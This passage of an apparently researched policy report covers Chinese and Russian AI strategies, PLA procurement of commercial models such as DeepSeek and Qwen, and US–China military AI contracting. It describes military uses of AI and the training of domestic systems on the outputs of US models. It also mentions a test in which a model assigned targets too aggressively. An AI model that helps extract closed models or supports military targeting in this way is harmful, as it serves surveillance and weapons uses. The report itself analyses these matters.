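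One of the plan's goals for 2025 was for China to have some world-leading AI technologies, and it now does. Kyle Chan, a Brookings scholar, told a US House committee that Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (Chan 2026). Chan credits Chinese laboratories with real advances in making models cheaper to run. He says some also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, but he doubts that this explains most of their progress. The plan's other goal for 2025, "major breakthroughs in basic theories", is harder to find evidence of, since researchers in the United States and Britain developed most of the central ideas behind current models.

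China clearly missed one of its economic targets, which was to make AI the main force behind industrial upgrading by 2025. Few economists would say that AI had become that by then. The government seems to agree, because its August 2025 policy gives 2030 as the date by which the "intelligent economy" should become a major source of growth.

China followed the plan more closely on regulation than on most of its other targets, though Western accounts seldom mention this part. A national committee published principles for responsible AI in 2019. By the end of 2023, regulators had issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and voices, and generative AI. China still has no comprehensive AI law, but the plan called only for a first set of laws and regulations by 2025.

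### AI Plus and the 90% target

The State Council set new priorities for AI in its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in English as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). "Plus" refers to adding AI to other fields, and the policy lists six: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. By 2025 China had the AI industry that the 2017 planners had needed to build, and the government wanted the rest of the country to use it.

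The policy works the same way as the 2017 plan. Ministries have followed it with versions for their own fields, including the *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* on energy and the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (both translated by CSET). The manufacturing version includes selecting 1,000 companies as models for others to copy.

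The AI Plus policy aims for the adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), on the government's English website, also describes the target as the spread of intelligent terminals and AI agents. AI Plus is best known abroad for the 90% figure, but the news digest Particle News' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan With Economy-Wide Adoption Target* misreports it as a goal to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, and the Axios article by VandeHei contains nearly the same error.

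Under the policy, smart terminals include phones and computers with AI functions, internet-connected cars, robots, household appliances and wearable devices such as watches. The State Council didn't explain in the policy what the 90% is a percentage of. It could be 90% of new phones and cars sold, which manufacturers could reach by adding an assistant to every model. It could also be 90% of people who own at least one device, or 90% of companies that use agents in their work, which would be far harder. A country could meet the easiest version of the target while AI contributed very little to its economic output.

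The target still shows Beijing's priorities, and it is ambitious under any of the stricter definitions. But it doesn't support the claim that China will soon run nearly its whole economy on AI. A Western government that measured itself against "90% of the economy" would be using a target that Beijing has not set.

American officials had made a similar mistake before. In October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence said that the Communist Party aimed to control 90% of the world's most advanced industries, including AI, through an industrial programme called Made in China 2025. But the programme's best-known figure was 70%, the share of key parts and materials that China wanted to make at home.

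### The five-year plan of March 2026

China's parliament adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. Five-year plans outrank policies for single technologies, and AI had never featured so heavily in one. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in the DigiChina collection, counted six mentions of AI in the 2021 plan, so the rise to 52 mentions in the new plan was steeper than the fivefold increase VandeHei reported.

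The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, shows how planners now want to coordinate AI development. They want computing centres to share capacity across the country, developers to design chips, models and cloud services that work together, and better training data for fields such as energy, health and finance. Public bodies will buy and rent computing power, partly so that small companies can afford it. The plan again includes the six fields of AI Plus, with examples such as forecasting wind and solar output or using robots in dangerous jobs. Its ambitions for AI extend to the military chapters, and the defence publisher Janes reports that the plan gives priority to the PLA's move towards intelligentised warfare, in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons.

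None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI, despite the enthusiasm for it. The closest is the core digital industries' share of economic output, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%, but the planners labelled that figure "anticipatory", meaning expected but not required. The binding targets, which officials are obliged to meet, cover years of schooling, carbon emissions, clean air and water, forests, and capacity to produce grain and energy.

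Adoption is also less advanced than the slogans suggest. Schaefer cites a state institute's estimate that the rate of cloud computing use among Chinese organisations is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Many state companies and public agencies run their own small data centres, which tie up scarce AI chips and use them inefficiently. This gap matters a good deal for a strategy built on adoption, because companies that can't easily rent computing power will find it hard to use AI on a large scale.

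### A bid for dominance or a development policy?

Western readers disagreed about the 2017 plan from the start. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company and of a board that advised the Pentagon, gave the most influential summary in November 2017. He said China would catch up with America by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. The plan did set targets for those three years, but Schmidt restated them as forecasts. He also overstated the 2025 target, which was to lead in only some technologies.

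CNAS made a more careful case for concern. Allen concluded that Chinese leaders saw AI as critical to future military and economic power, wanted to lead the world in it, and hoped to use it to skip a stage of military development. By this reasoning, a country with few aircraft carriers has less to lose by moving straight to cheap unmanned submarines that could threaten American carriers. Allen also met Chinese officials who worried that AI would make accidental war more likely. Allen thought American commentary was often far from the facts.

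The other reading emphasises China's problems at home. Creemers and colleagues described the plan as "not a moonshot", because it had no single clear goal. They compared it to a list for Santa Claus, with some phrases included only to keep rival ministries happy. They thought Chinese officials were mainly concerned with the cost of health care in an ageing country, crowded cities and unaccountable local administrators, and that it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. They still took it seriously as policy, because leaders had committed political capital to it and would also fund it. Kania, who wrote the last part of the commentary, was more worried than the others and thought China might surpass the United States.

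Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University, tried to measure the threat in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). The paper's index of each country's hardware, data, research and companies gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. Ding later argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through the economy, and that spreading it matters more for national power. Schaefer's figures on cloud computing fit that argument well.

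China's leaders feared depending on foreign technology. The 2017 plan listed chips and software among the country's weaknesses, and Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that core AI technologies had to be in China's own hands. Self-reliance would make China less vulnerable to American pressure. Chinese officials can see that as protection, while American officials see a rival they will soon be unable to influence.

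The evidence supports a middle position that leans towards development. China did set out to be first, and Western governments were right to see a challenge, because only one country can be the world's primary centre of innovation and in 2017 that country was the United States. But the plan sets out no programme for controlling other countries, and any large government worried about growth might take most of its measures. Chorzempa notes that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 has a lot in common with the Chinese five-year plan, including military language and a constant emphasis on acceleration. The serious grounds for alarm in the 2017 plan are its explicit link to the armed forces and its promotion of surveillance, which are narrower concerns than dominance.

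### Superintelligence or adoption?

Since about 2023 the argument has shifted to whether Beijing is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, and then superintelligence. The answer affects policy. According to The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, reaching AGI before China was reportedly a significant motive for American strategy under President Biden, including the limits on chip sales.

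Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories and schools, and that AGI is not their goal. In Chan's account, they concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and machines such as robots and self-driving cars. The Chinese company Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

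CSET's analysts disagree. They were answering articles by Schmidt, who had by then come to criticise American companies for their fixation on AGI, and by Jack Shanahan, a retired general. Both men praised China for concentrating on practical uses. CSET's analysts accept that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but argue that the state has never given up on AGI and backs several routes to it at once, including large language models, computing modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most promising route. If they are right, factory robots are both a practical use of AI and an experiment on the way to AGI, and Chan's evidence for adoption would also partly support CSET's argument.

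The official documents contain evidence for both sides of the debate over whether China is pursuing AGI. The 2017 plan included research on human-machine systems whose learning and reflection would approach or exceed human intelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI. The South China Morning Post observed that AI Plus stops short of pursuing it. The 2026 five-year plan mentioned exploring pathways to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI.

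Even the translation of that phrase is disputed. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina collection, prefers "general-purpose AI", meaning AI with many uses, and contrasts it with the American idea of a humanlike mind. But the Chinese words are also the standard term for AGI, and the state news agency Xinhua translated them that way in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Costigan's stronger point is that the phrase appears once in a five-year plan and not at all in the government's 2026 work report, where officials look for their immediate tasks. Beijing treats AGI as worth exploring but has set no date or target for it.

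Chinese companies have more ambitious AI goals than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said he wants to build AGI, and Alibaba's leaders talk about superintelligence. The state lets them try and would benefit if they succeeded. So even if a Western government is wrong about Beijing's plan, it can still face a Chinese company with a very powerful model.

China's shortage of advanced chips makes it hard to infer Beijing's aims from its actions. A government that wanted superintelligence but couldn't get enough computing power would, while it waited, favour much the same cheap, efficient models and practical uses as one that wanted only adoption. The spending gap is therefore weaker evidence of Chinese preferences than it seems, since it also reflects American restrictions and scarcer capital. American Affairs, a policy journal, warns against assuming that Chinese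 leaders have merely settled for second best, and suggests that they may sincerely define winning differently.

Better evidence would be a decision that makes sense only for a government in a hurry to reach AGI, such as taking scarce chips from ordinary companies to give to one laboratory, or stopping China's best developers from publishing their models. There is little public sign of either. The 2026 plan spreads computing power widely, supports open models, and provides only for feasibility studies on the very largest computing clusters. A secret programme is possible, though one on the American scale would need power stations and hundreds of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. On the public evidence, adoption is the main policy and AGI is a research interest that the state supports at modest cost. Chan does compare one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, the American crash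 programme that built the atomic bomb, but that effort aims to make advanced chips without foreign help, and the chips could be used for either adoption or AGI.

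## How commercial AI reaches the Chinese military

China's 2017 plan called for civilian AI to serve the armed forces. Purchasing records are better evidence of whether that happened than the plan itself. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises many of its smaller purchases online, partly to attract companies that have never worked for it, and researchers in Washington have collected thousands of these notices. According to the notices, the PLA buys AI-related goods from hundreds of private firms, still gives its largest contracts to state arms makers, and requests by name models that anyone can download.

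### Fusion as party policy

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian organisations and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods as well. That mainly helped the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and under Xi Jinping the policy's main military purpose has been to bring civilian technology into the PLA. Xi also wants more competition among the PLA's suppliers, because the state-owned conglomerates that dominate the arms industry have long been inefficient.

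Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the Politburo created a party commission, chaired by Xi, to oversee it. A party commission ranks above the ministries, so it can settle disputes between civilian officials and generals. The industry ministry supervises the main defence universities, and an agency under it licenses arms suppliers. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, buys equipment through its own department. Provinces and cities run industrial parks for fusion companies. As with the AI plan, Beijing sets the direction and many other bodies compete to follow it.

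Chinese officials now use the term less in public. McFaul and colleagues don't know why, but they see no change in the goals.

### The routes technology takes

The simplest route is a sale. A PLA unit publishes a notice, companies bid, and the winner delivers software or equipment. Firms bid even for small jobs, because the PLA may invite a supplier that does well to later contracts that it never advertises. These contracts can pay better than civilian work, and registered military suppliers also get subsidies.

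Joint laboratories let commercial AI companies and military suppliers work together before there is a product. In January 2018 Baidu, best known for its search engine, set up a joint laboratory for command-and-control technology with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. Little is publicly known about its results.

Universities do research for the PLA under contract, and some have standing agreements with the arms industry, as Shanghai Jiao Tong University does with state makers of aircraft and warships. Universities can also obtain goods that a military unit would struggle to import. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed AI chips for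 about $1.7 million, using their academic status to justify the imports and obscuring their links to military and intelligence bodies. Fifty-six chips would fill about seven ordinary AI servers, enough for several research groups but far too few to train a frontier model.

State investment is another route. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded the drone maker Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and the regional governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it. The PLA Rocket Force has flown Tengden's TB-001 combat drone on reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues treat Tengden as a model of what Beijing wants from military-civil fusion, since private companies had rarely sold the PLA a complete weapon system. But its founder came from the state arms industry, so Tengden is stronger evidence that private ownership is spreading among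 arms makers than that civilian technology is reaching them.

The Chinese military can use open-weight models without any contact with their developers. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), and by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A PLA unit can download Qwen as easily as any other user, and Alibaba can neither detect nor prevent this. The PLA can use foreign open-weight models too. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at PLA institutions had built a military chatbot on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

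Military researchers can use even models whose weights are secret, by training their own models on the answers. A researcher puts thousands of questions to the model, saves the replies, and uses them to train a smaller model that runs on the researcher's own machines. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models in this way (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

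These routes differ in how much the civilian developer knows. A company that bids for a PLA contract has chosen to supply the military, unlike a company whose model military users download. American reports on military-civil fusion often don't distinguish between the two.

### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. Mechanisation supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatisation connects them through sensors and data networks. Intelligentisation adds AI, which is supposed to interpret the data and speed up decisions. In October 2017, three months after the AI plan came out, Xi told the PLA to accelerate intelligentisation. The PLA's term for the kind of war that would result is "intelligentised warfare".

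The doctrine treats an enemy's forces as a system, and aims to paralyse it by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that let its parts work together. If an American carrier group approached Taiwan, satellites, drones and underwater microphones would each pick up fragments, such as a radar signal or an unusual noise. Software would match the fragments, estimate which ship is the carrier and which one coordinates the air defences, and propose which missile units should fire at which ship. A commander would then approve or reject the proposal. Staff officers can do the software's work without AI, but more slowly, and the ships may have moved by the time they finish.

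The PLA has asked for tools for most of these steps. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which PLA units described what they wanted companies to build. Many of the requests concerned finding ships and submarines or countering satellites, two areas in which the PLA thinks the United States is ahead. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

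Other requests had less to do with battle. Units wanted software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, and tools for making and detecting deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or sound). One security system was to include more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another tool would search payment records from the apps WeChat and Alipay for signs of gambling, quite possibly by the PLA's own soldiers. Probasco and colleagues often could not tell whom the PLA wanted to watch.

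Every large military is working on decision-support software, and the US Maven Smart System is one of the best-known examples. The PLA has an extra motive because it does not trust its own officers' judgement. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that the PLA's newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, and doubts that the PLA can keep that promise. Officers will find it hard to overrule software that their superiors bought because they doubted the officers' judgement.

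### Counting the contracts

CSET has done most of the counting of the PLA's AI purchases. Its *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined what the PLA was buying at the time, because most earlier work, CSET observed, had dealt with the PLA's ambitions. Among more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned arms makers had published, it found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Of seven kinds of system, the PLA bought command software and automated targeting least often. The most promising uses were office jobs such as analysing intelligence and predicting when equipment would need repair. Some units seemed to buy drones through an online marketplace much like eBay.

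McFaul and colleagues ran a broader search four years later, collecting award notices, which name the winner of a contract, from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched the notices for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm", then checked the project titles against a second list. Separately, they used an OpenAI model to classify whether each notice was related to AI. A person decided the cases where the two methods gave different results. This left 2,857 notices.

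Not all of the contracts involve much AI, and some are probably for ordinary computing. The second list includes words as general as "data", "server" and "experiment", and the definition covers plain data collection and hardware that "may" run AI.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The study looks closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies.

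| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The first two figures for state-owned companies are calculated from other numbers in the study. Companies that report no state ownership won nearly half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. The state-owned CETC won 90 contracts, the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, and Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has long worked for the arms industry, won 33.

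The most successful private company was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and one for a decision-support system. Until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, the government's chosen platform for speech technology. iFlytek then sold its shares, but the new owners' ultimate beneficiaries included iFlytek executives. The United States had put iFlytek on its trade blacklist in 2019, after it helped build the surveillance system in Xinjiang. A check of company names alone might have missed the connection. McFaul and colleagues classified companies by what the companies reported about themselves, and assume that many of the 243 have informal or hidden links to the state.

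It is just as hard to tell which universities work with the military. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, keeps a list of Chinese universities rated by their military links. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the institute rated 14 as medium or low risk and did not list eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles perceive their surroundings. A European or American university that relied on the list to vet partners could have missed these links.

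The notices exclude classified purchases, and a set from early 2023 is missing. About three-quarters of them state a price, and those prices add up to $535.5 million over two years. That is around a thousandth of China's military spending over the same period, which runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices published between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20%, though the study gives 16%. The increase may mean that the PLA bought more AI, or that it advertised more of what it bought.

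An award notice is evidence that the PLA ordered something from a particular supplier, but not that the product arrived, worked, or spread beyond one unit. A request for proposals is weaker evidence, since the PLA may never have found a supplier. CSET's two collections of notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants and whom it turns to, but not of how well it would fight with AI.

### DeepSeek and other models in PLA tenders

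DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, changed Western views of how far behind China was. It also interested the PLA. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from about six months of that year seeking tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters did its own count, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), and found a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen, but it could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau had seen. Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that appear on the PLA's procurement platform every day, but most of those are for other things.

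Private companies won most of the DeepSeek work. They are mainly integrators, which install other developers' models and adapt them for customers. Shanxi 100 Trust, a company from northern China, won one of the biggest contracts. It builds its computers around Huawei's processors and AI chips and has clearance for classified projects. Since the model is free, integrators compete on how quickly they can get it running on the customer's machines. Small private firms can be good at that, and Cheung and Lau suggest that state companies are slower to adapt.

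The tenders cover a wide range of tasks. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or to support "psychological attack". In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise attack and defence, with DeepSeek and other models supporting "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

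In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives added newer cases in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the earliest was an October 2024 notice for GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system on which developers could use both Qwen and DeepSeek. A notice in May named four model families, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, and required all of them to work on an internal network with no internet access, which is possible only if the buyer holds the models' weights. The report also cites a notice of 10 July for a cyber range, with the same two phrases about attack and penetration. This notice may well concern the Anhui project, so it is safer not to count it as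 a second case.

In one of the July notices, the buyer wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to draft and check patient records and help with clinical decisions. Medical uses like this also count as military use of commercial AI, so the number of tenders that name DeepSeek is a poor guide to its use in weapons or command.

The most serious allegation in the House report is that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the company and the unit. If they are right, Zhipu knows it is dealing with the PLA, which a tender naming its model cannot show. The published report does not describe what the visitors discussed, but it has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than outsiders can check.

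Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful these models are. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, wrote that DeepSeek's design used about 40% less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class. Another paper put DeepSeek at an eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use, so these comparisons rest on guesses. Researchers at an army artillery academy were more sceptical. According to Cheung and Lau, they found R1 too large for small vehicles and said the "more compact" V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters, so the size comparison is wrong, though it is unclear who made the error. The complaint about targeting is more serious because a model of any size is dangerous if it picks too many targets.

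Western estimates of actual use are cautious. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it "very likely" that the PLA and the Chinese arms industry had adapted Chinese and foreign language models for intelligence work, but only "likely" that the PLA had bought generative AI for that purpose.

### A laboratory's request for sixteen chips

Civilian products can end up in military research. McFaul and Bresnick report that in a May 2025 tender, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules bar from sale to China. The laboratory wanted them for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, and said it would use DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters.

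Both names appear to refer to civilian products that anyone could download for free. "DeepSeek-70B" is almost certainly a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers and released alongside R1 in January 2025. So the laboratory was probably planning to run a modified American model on American chips. Meta's licence forbids military use, except by the United States and some of its allies, but Meta cannot enforce that on a closed network in China.

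The laboratory may have wanted sixteen H100 chips to retrain the larger model on military data. Just running both models would take only three chips, since each chip holds 80 gigabytes and the models need 140 and 64 gigabytes at the normal two bytes per parameter. Fully retraining a model by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for the larger one, which would just fit in the 1,280 gigabytes that sixteen chips hold. The laboratory may also have wanted the chips for physics simulations or to serve many users at once.

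An object's electromagnetic and infrared characteristics describe how it reflects radar and gives off heat. Engineers model them to make aircraft harder to detect and to develop missiles that can identify ships, but also for civilian work such as designing antennas. A PLA laboratory most likely had a military purpose, but the description fits several military uses.

The buyer's identity, the chips, the two models and the research topic are documented, but the retraining, the link to Llama and the military purpose are inferences. No public record shows that the laboratory received the chips or finished the research, or that DeepSeek or Alibaba had any part in it.

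### Harder than the slogan

Military-civil fusion has made less progress than its prominence in American speeches suggests. State companies still face little competition for major weapons. Many requests for proposals require a bidder to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest start-ups. Most of the projects have small budgets, and delivery is often due within three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think that many of them are trials, which can succeed in one unit without spreading to others.

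There is some evidence of real competition. In CSET's contract data, private companies won 61% of the contracts they bid for, about the same as universities (61%) and state companies (63%). But each notice lists only the three best bids, so the data omit firms that came fourth or lower, and companies may avoid tenders they expect to lose. McFaul and colleagues also can't say whether fusion policy caused the growth in private suppliers. China's private technology sector grew enormously in the same years, and the PLA might have bought from it without the policy.

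The Pentagon publishes a yearly list of what it calls Chinese military companies. On 8 June 2026 it named Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as supporters of the Chinese military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military*, 2026). The list now has 188 companies, including the robot maker Unitree (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*, 2026). Since 30 June the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign contracts with them directly. Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the label (Liu, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, 2026), and Alibaba threatened to sue (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026).

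A company can be listed without proof that it works for the PLA. The law covers firms that contribute to China's defence industry through fusion, and certain kinds of state support or a location in a fusion zone can be enough. American courts have sometimes found the evidence weak. In 2021 a federal judge suspended the phone maker Xiaomi's listing under an earlier version of the law. The Pentagon had relied on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025. The judge did not accept that the Communist Party controlled DJI, but upheld the listing partly because its drones had substantial military uses.

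PLA tenders that name Qwen do not prove that Alibaba works with the Chinese military. Airbnb told the House committees that it ran customised Qwen models for customer support and had never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. A PLA unit could also use Qwen without dealing with Alibaba. A contract with the PLA, or proof that Alibaba's engineers had adapted a model for military use, would be better evidence against the company.

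### American companies and the Pentagon

The United States also wants its armed forces to use the best civilian AI. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At its maximum value, one of these contracts would be worth more than a third of all the priced contracts in CSET's two years of Chinese data combined. This comparison makes China look more restrained than it is, because the Pentagon may never spend the full amounts and the PLA keeps its most important contracts secret. Still, no published Chinese contract with a frontier developer is close to $200 million.

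American companies can refuse military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025.

Refusing the military has since become riskier for American AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that it had to be free to use what it bought for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI reached its own agreement to provide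 models for classified networks. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one.

No leading Chinese AI company has publicly refused to work with the PLA, let alone taken it to court. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and most large private companies have a Communist Party committee. Managers with customers abroad still have good reasons to avoid military work, and they could quietly decline to bid. But outsiders would probably never hear of it, and if an official insisted, the company could not count on the courts or the press to defend it.

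China and the United States differ less in what they disclose about military AI than one might expect. American contract databases, company filings and congressional hearings reveal a lot, although the classified budget hides many AI projects. PLA procurement notices can be specific about sensitive subjects such as cyberattacks and satellite warfare, because the PLA needs unfamiliar companies to understand what it wants. But the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. When Reuters asked about military AI in 2025, neither the Chinese defence ministry nor DeepSeek replied, and no Chinese parliamentary committee is likely to press them for answers.

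These differences matter to American citizens, who have some say in how their government uses AI, and to companies that want to set limits. They would do little to reassure Beijing, because four of the leading American developers have signed contracts directly with the Pentagon. China could list all four under the same standard the United States applied to Alibaba.

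## Russia's national AI strategy and its use of AI in the war on Ukraine

Russia's AI industry consists mainly of Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, an internet company. It has nothing like the hundreds of private AI firms that sell to the Chinese military. But Russia has been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine since February 2022, and European governments worry far more about the small AI systems in its drones than about its language models. Russia's national AI strategy explains little of what has happened at the front.

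### The 2019 strategy

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first national AI strategy on 10 October 2019, two years after he told schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), CSET's English translation of the strategy, lists its goals as people's well-being, national security, the rule of law and a competitive economy, "including leading positions the world over" in AI.

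Russia's national AI strategy based its case mainly on the country's people, citing good schooling in mathematics and physics, pupils who regularly won international programming contests, and a growing community of data specialists. It also warned that a few leading companies abroad were building barriers to keep others out of the market, and that Russia would fall behind economically if it did too little.

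Most of the strategy's goals had a deadline of 2024 or 2030. By 2024, Russian processors were to match foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency. By 2030, they were to be on sale around the world, Russian software companies were to be among the global leaders, and the shortage of specialists was to end. The strategy also named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an aim of basic research, more plainly than any Chinese plan of the time. Western analysts who search Chinese documents for mentions of AGI have paid little attention to the Russian strategy, presumably because few of them thought Russia could build it.

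"Technological sovereignty," meaning the use of mainly domestic technology, was already one of the strategy's seven principles. But the strategy was also fairly open to the world. It called for easier work permits for foreign scientists, more Russians at international conferences, and open-source software that developers everywhere would use.

CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) criticised the national strategy for lacking a budget, firm deadlines and any means of enforcement. It was not even clear who led the government commission in charge. The criticism about deadlines is a little harsh, since the strategy set two target years, but many of its targets were no more precise than "a significant increase". The strategy left the numbers to a later government plan.

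Some of Russia's numerical targets for AI were easy to beat. Russia's Ministry of Science and Higher Education, in *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* ("In 2024 publications on AI exceeded the target values"), counted 165 Russian AI articles in top-quartile journals, against a target of 90, and 111 papers at the best conferences. NeurIPS, one of those conferences, accepted more than 4,000 papers that year.

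The target for processors was much harder, and Russia missed it completely. Its best-known designs, Elbrus and Baikal, depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which stopped making them after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's own factories are about twenty years behind the leading chipmakers.

### The 2024 revision

In November 2023 Putin promised a much more ambitious strategy. The decree that followed in February 2024 contained around 40 pages of changes, according to the state news agency TASS. The problems it listed included "unfriendly" countries restricting Russia's access to AI, and shortages of computing power, skilled staff and innovative research. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) also lists dependence on imported hardware and low use of AI by the government.

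The revision also replaced some of the vague goals with figures.

| Indicator | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales of AI development and related services | 12 billion roubles | At least 60 billion roubles (about $656 million) |
| University graduates in AI each year | 3,000 | 15,500 |
| Citizens who trust AI | 55% | At least 80% |

The sales target is modest. AI software sales reached 25 billion roubles in 2025, so growth of about 19% a year would meet it if both figures cover the same things. They may not, because Russian officials count the industry in very different ways. Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI* quotes Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin as putting the 2022 AI market at almost 650 billion roubles, more than fifty times the decree's figure for that year.

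The strategy's best-known figure is the 11 trillion roubles (about $137 billion) that AI should add to Russia's economic output by 2030. The figure dates from the 2024 revision, though news reports in November 2025 presented it as a goal that Putin had just set. In May 2024 the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024) described the expected effect as "up to" 11.2 trillion. By November 2025 this upper estimate had in effect become a minimum, as Putin wanted AI to contribute more than 11 trillion.

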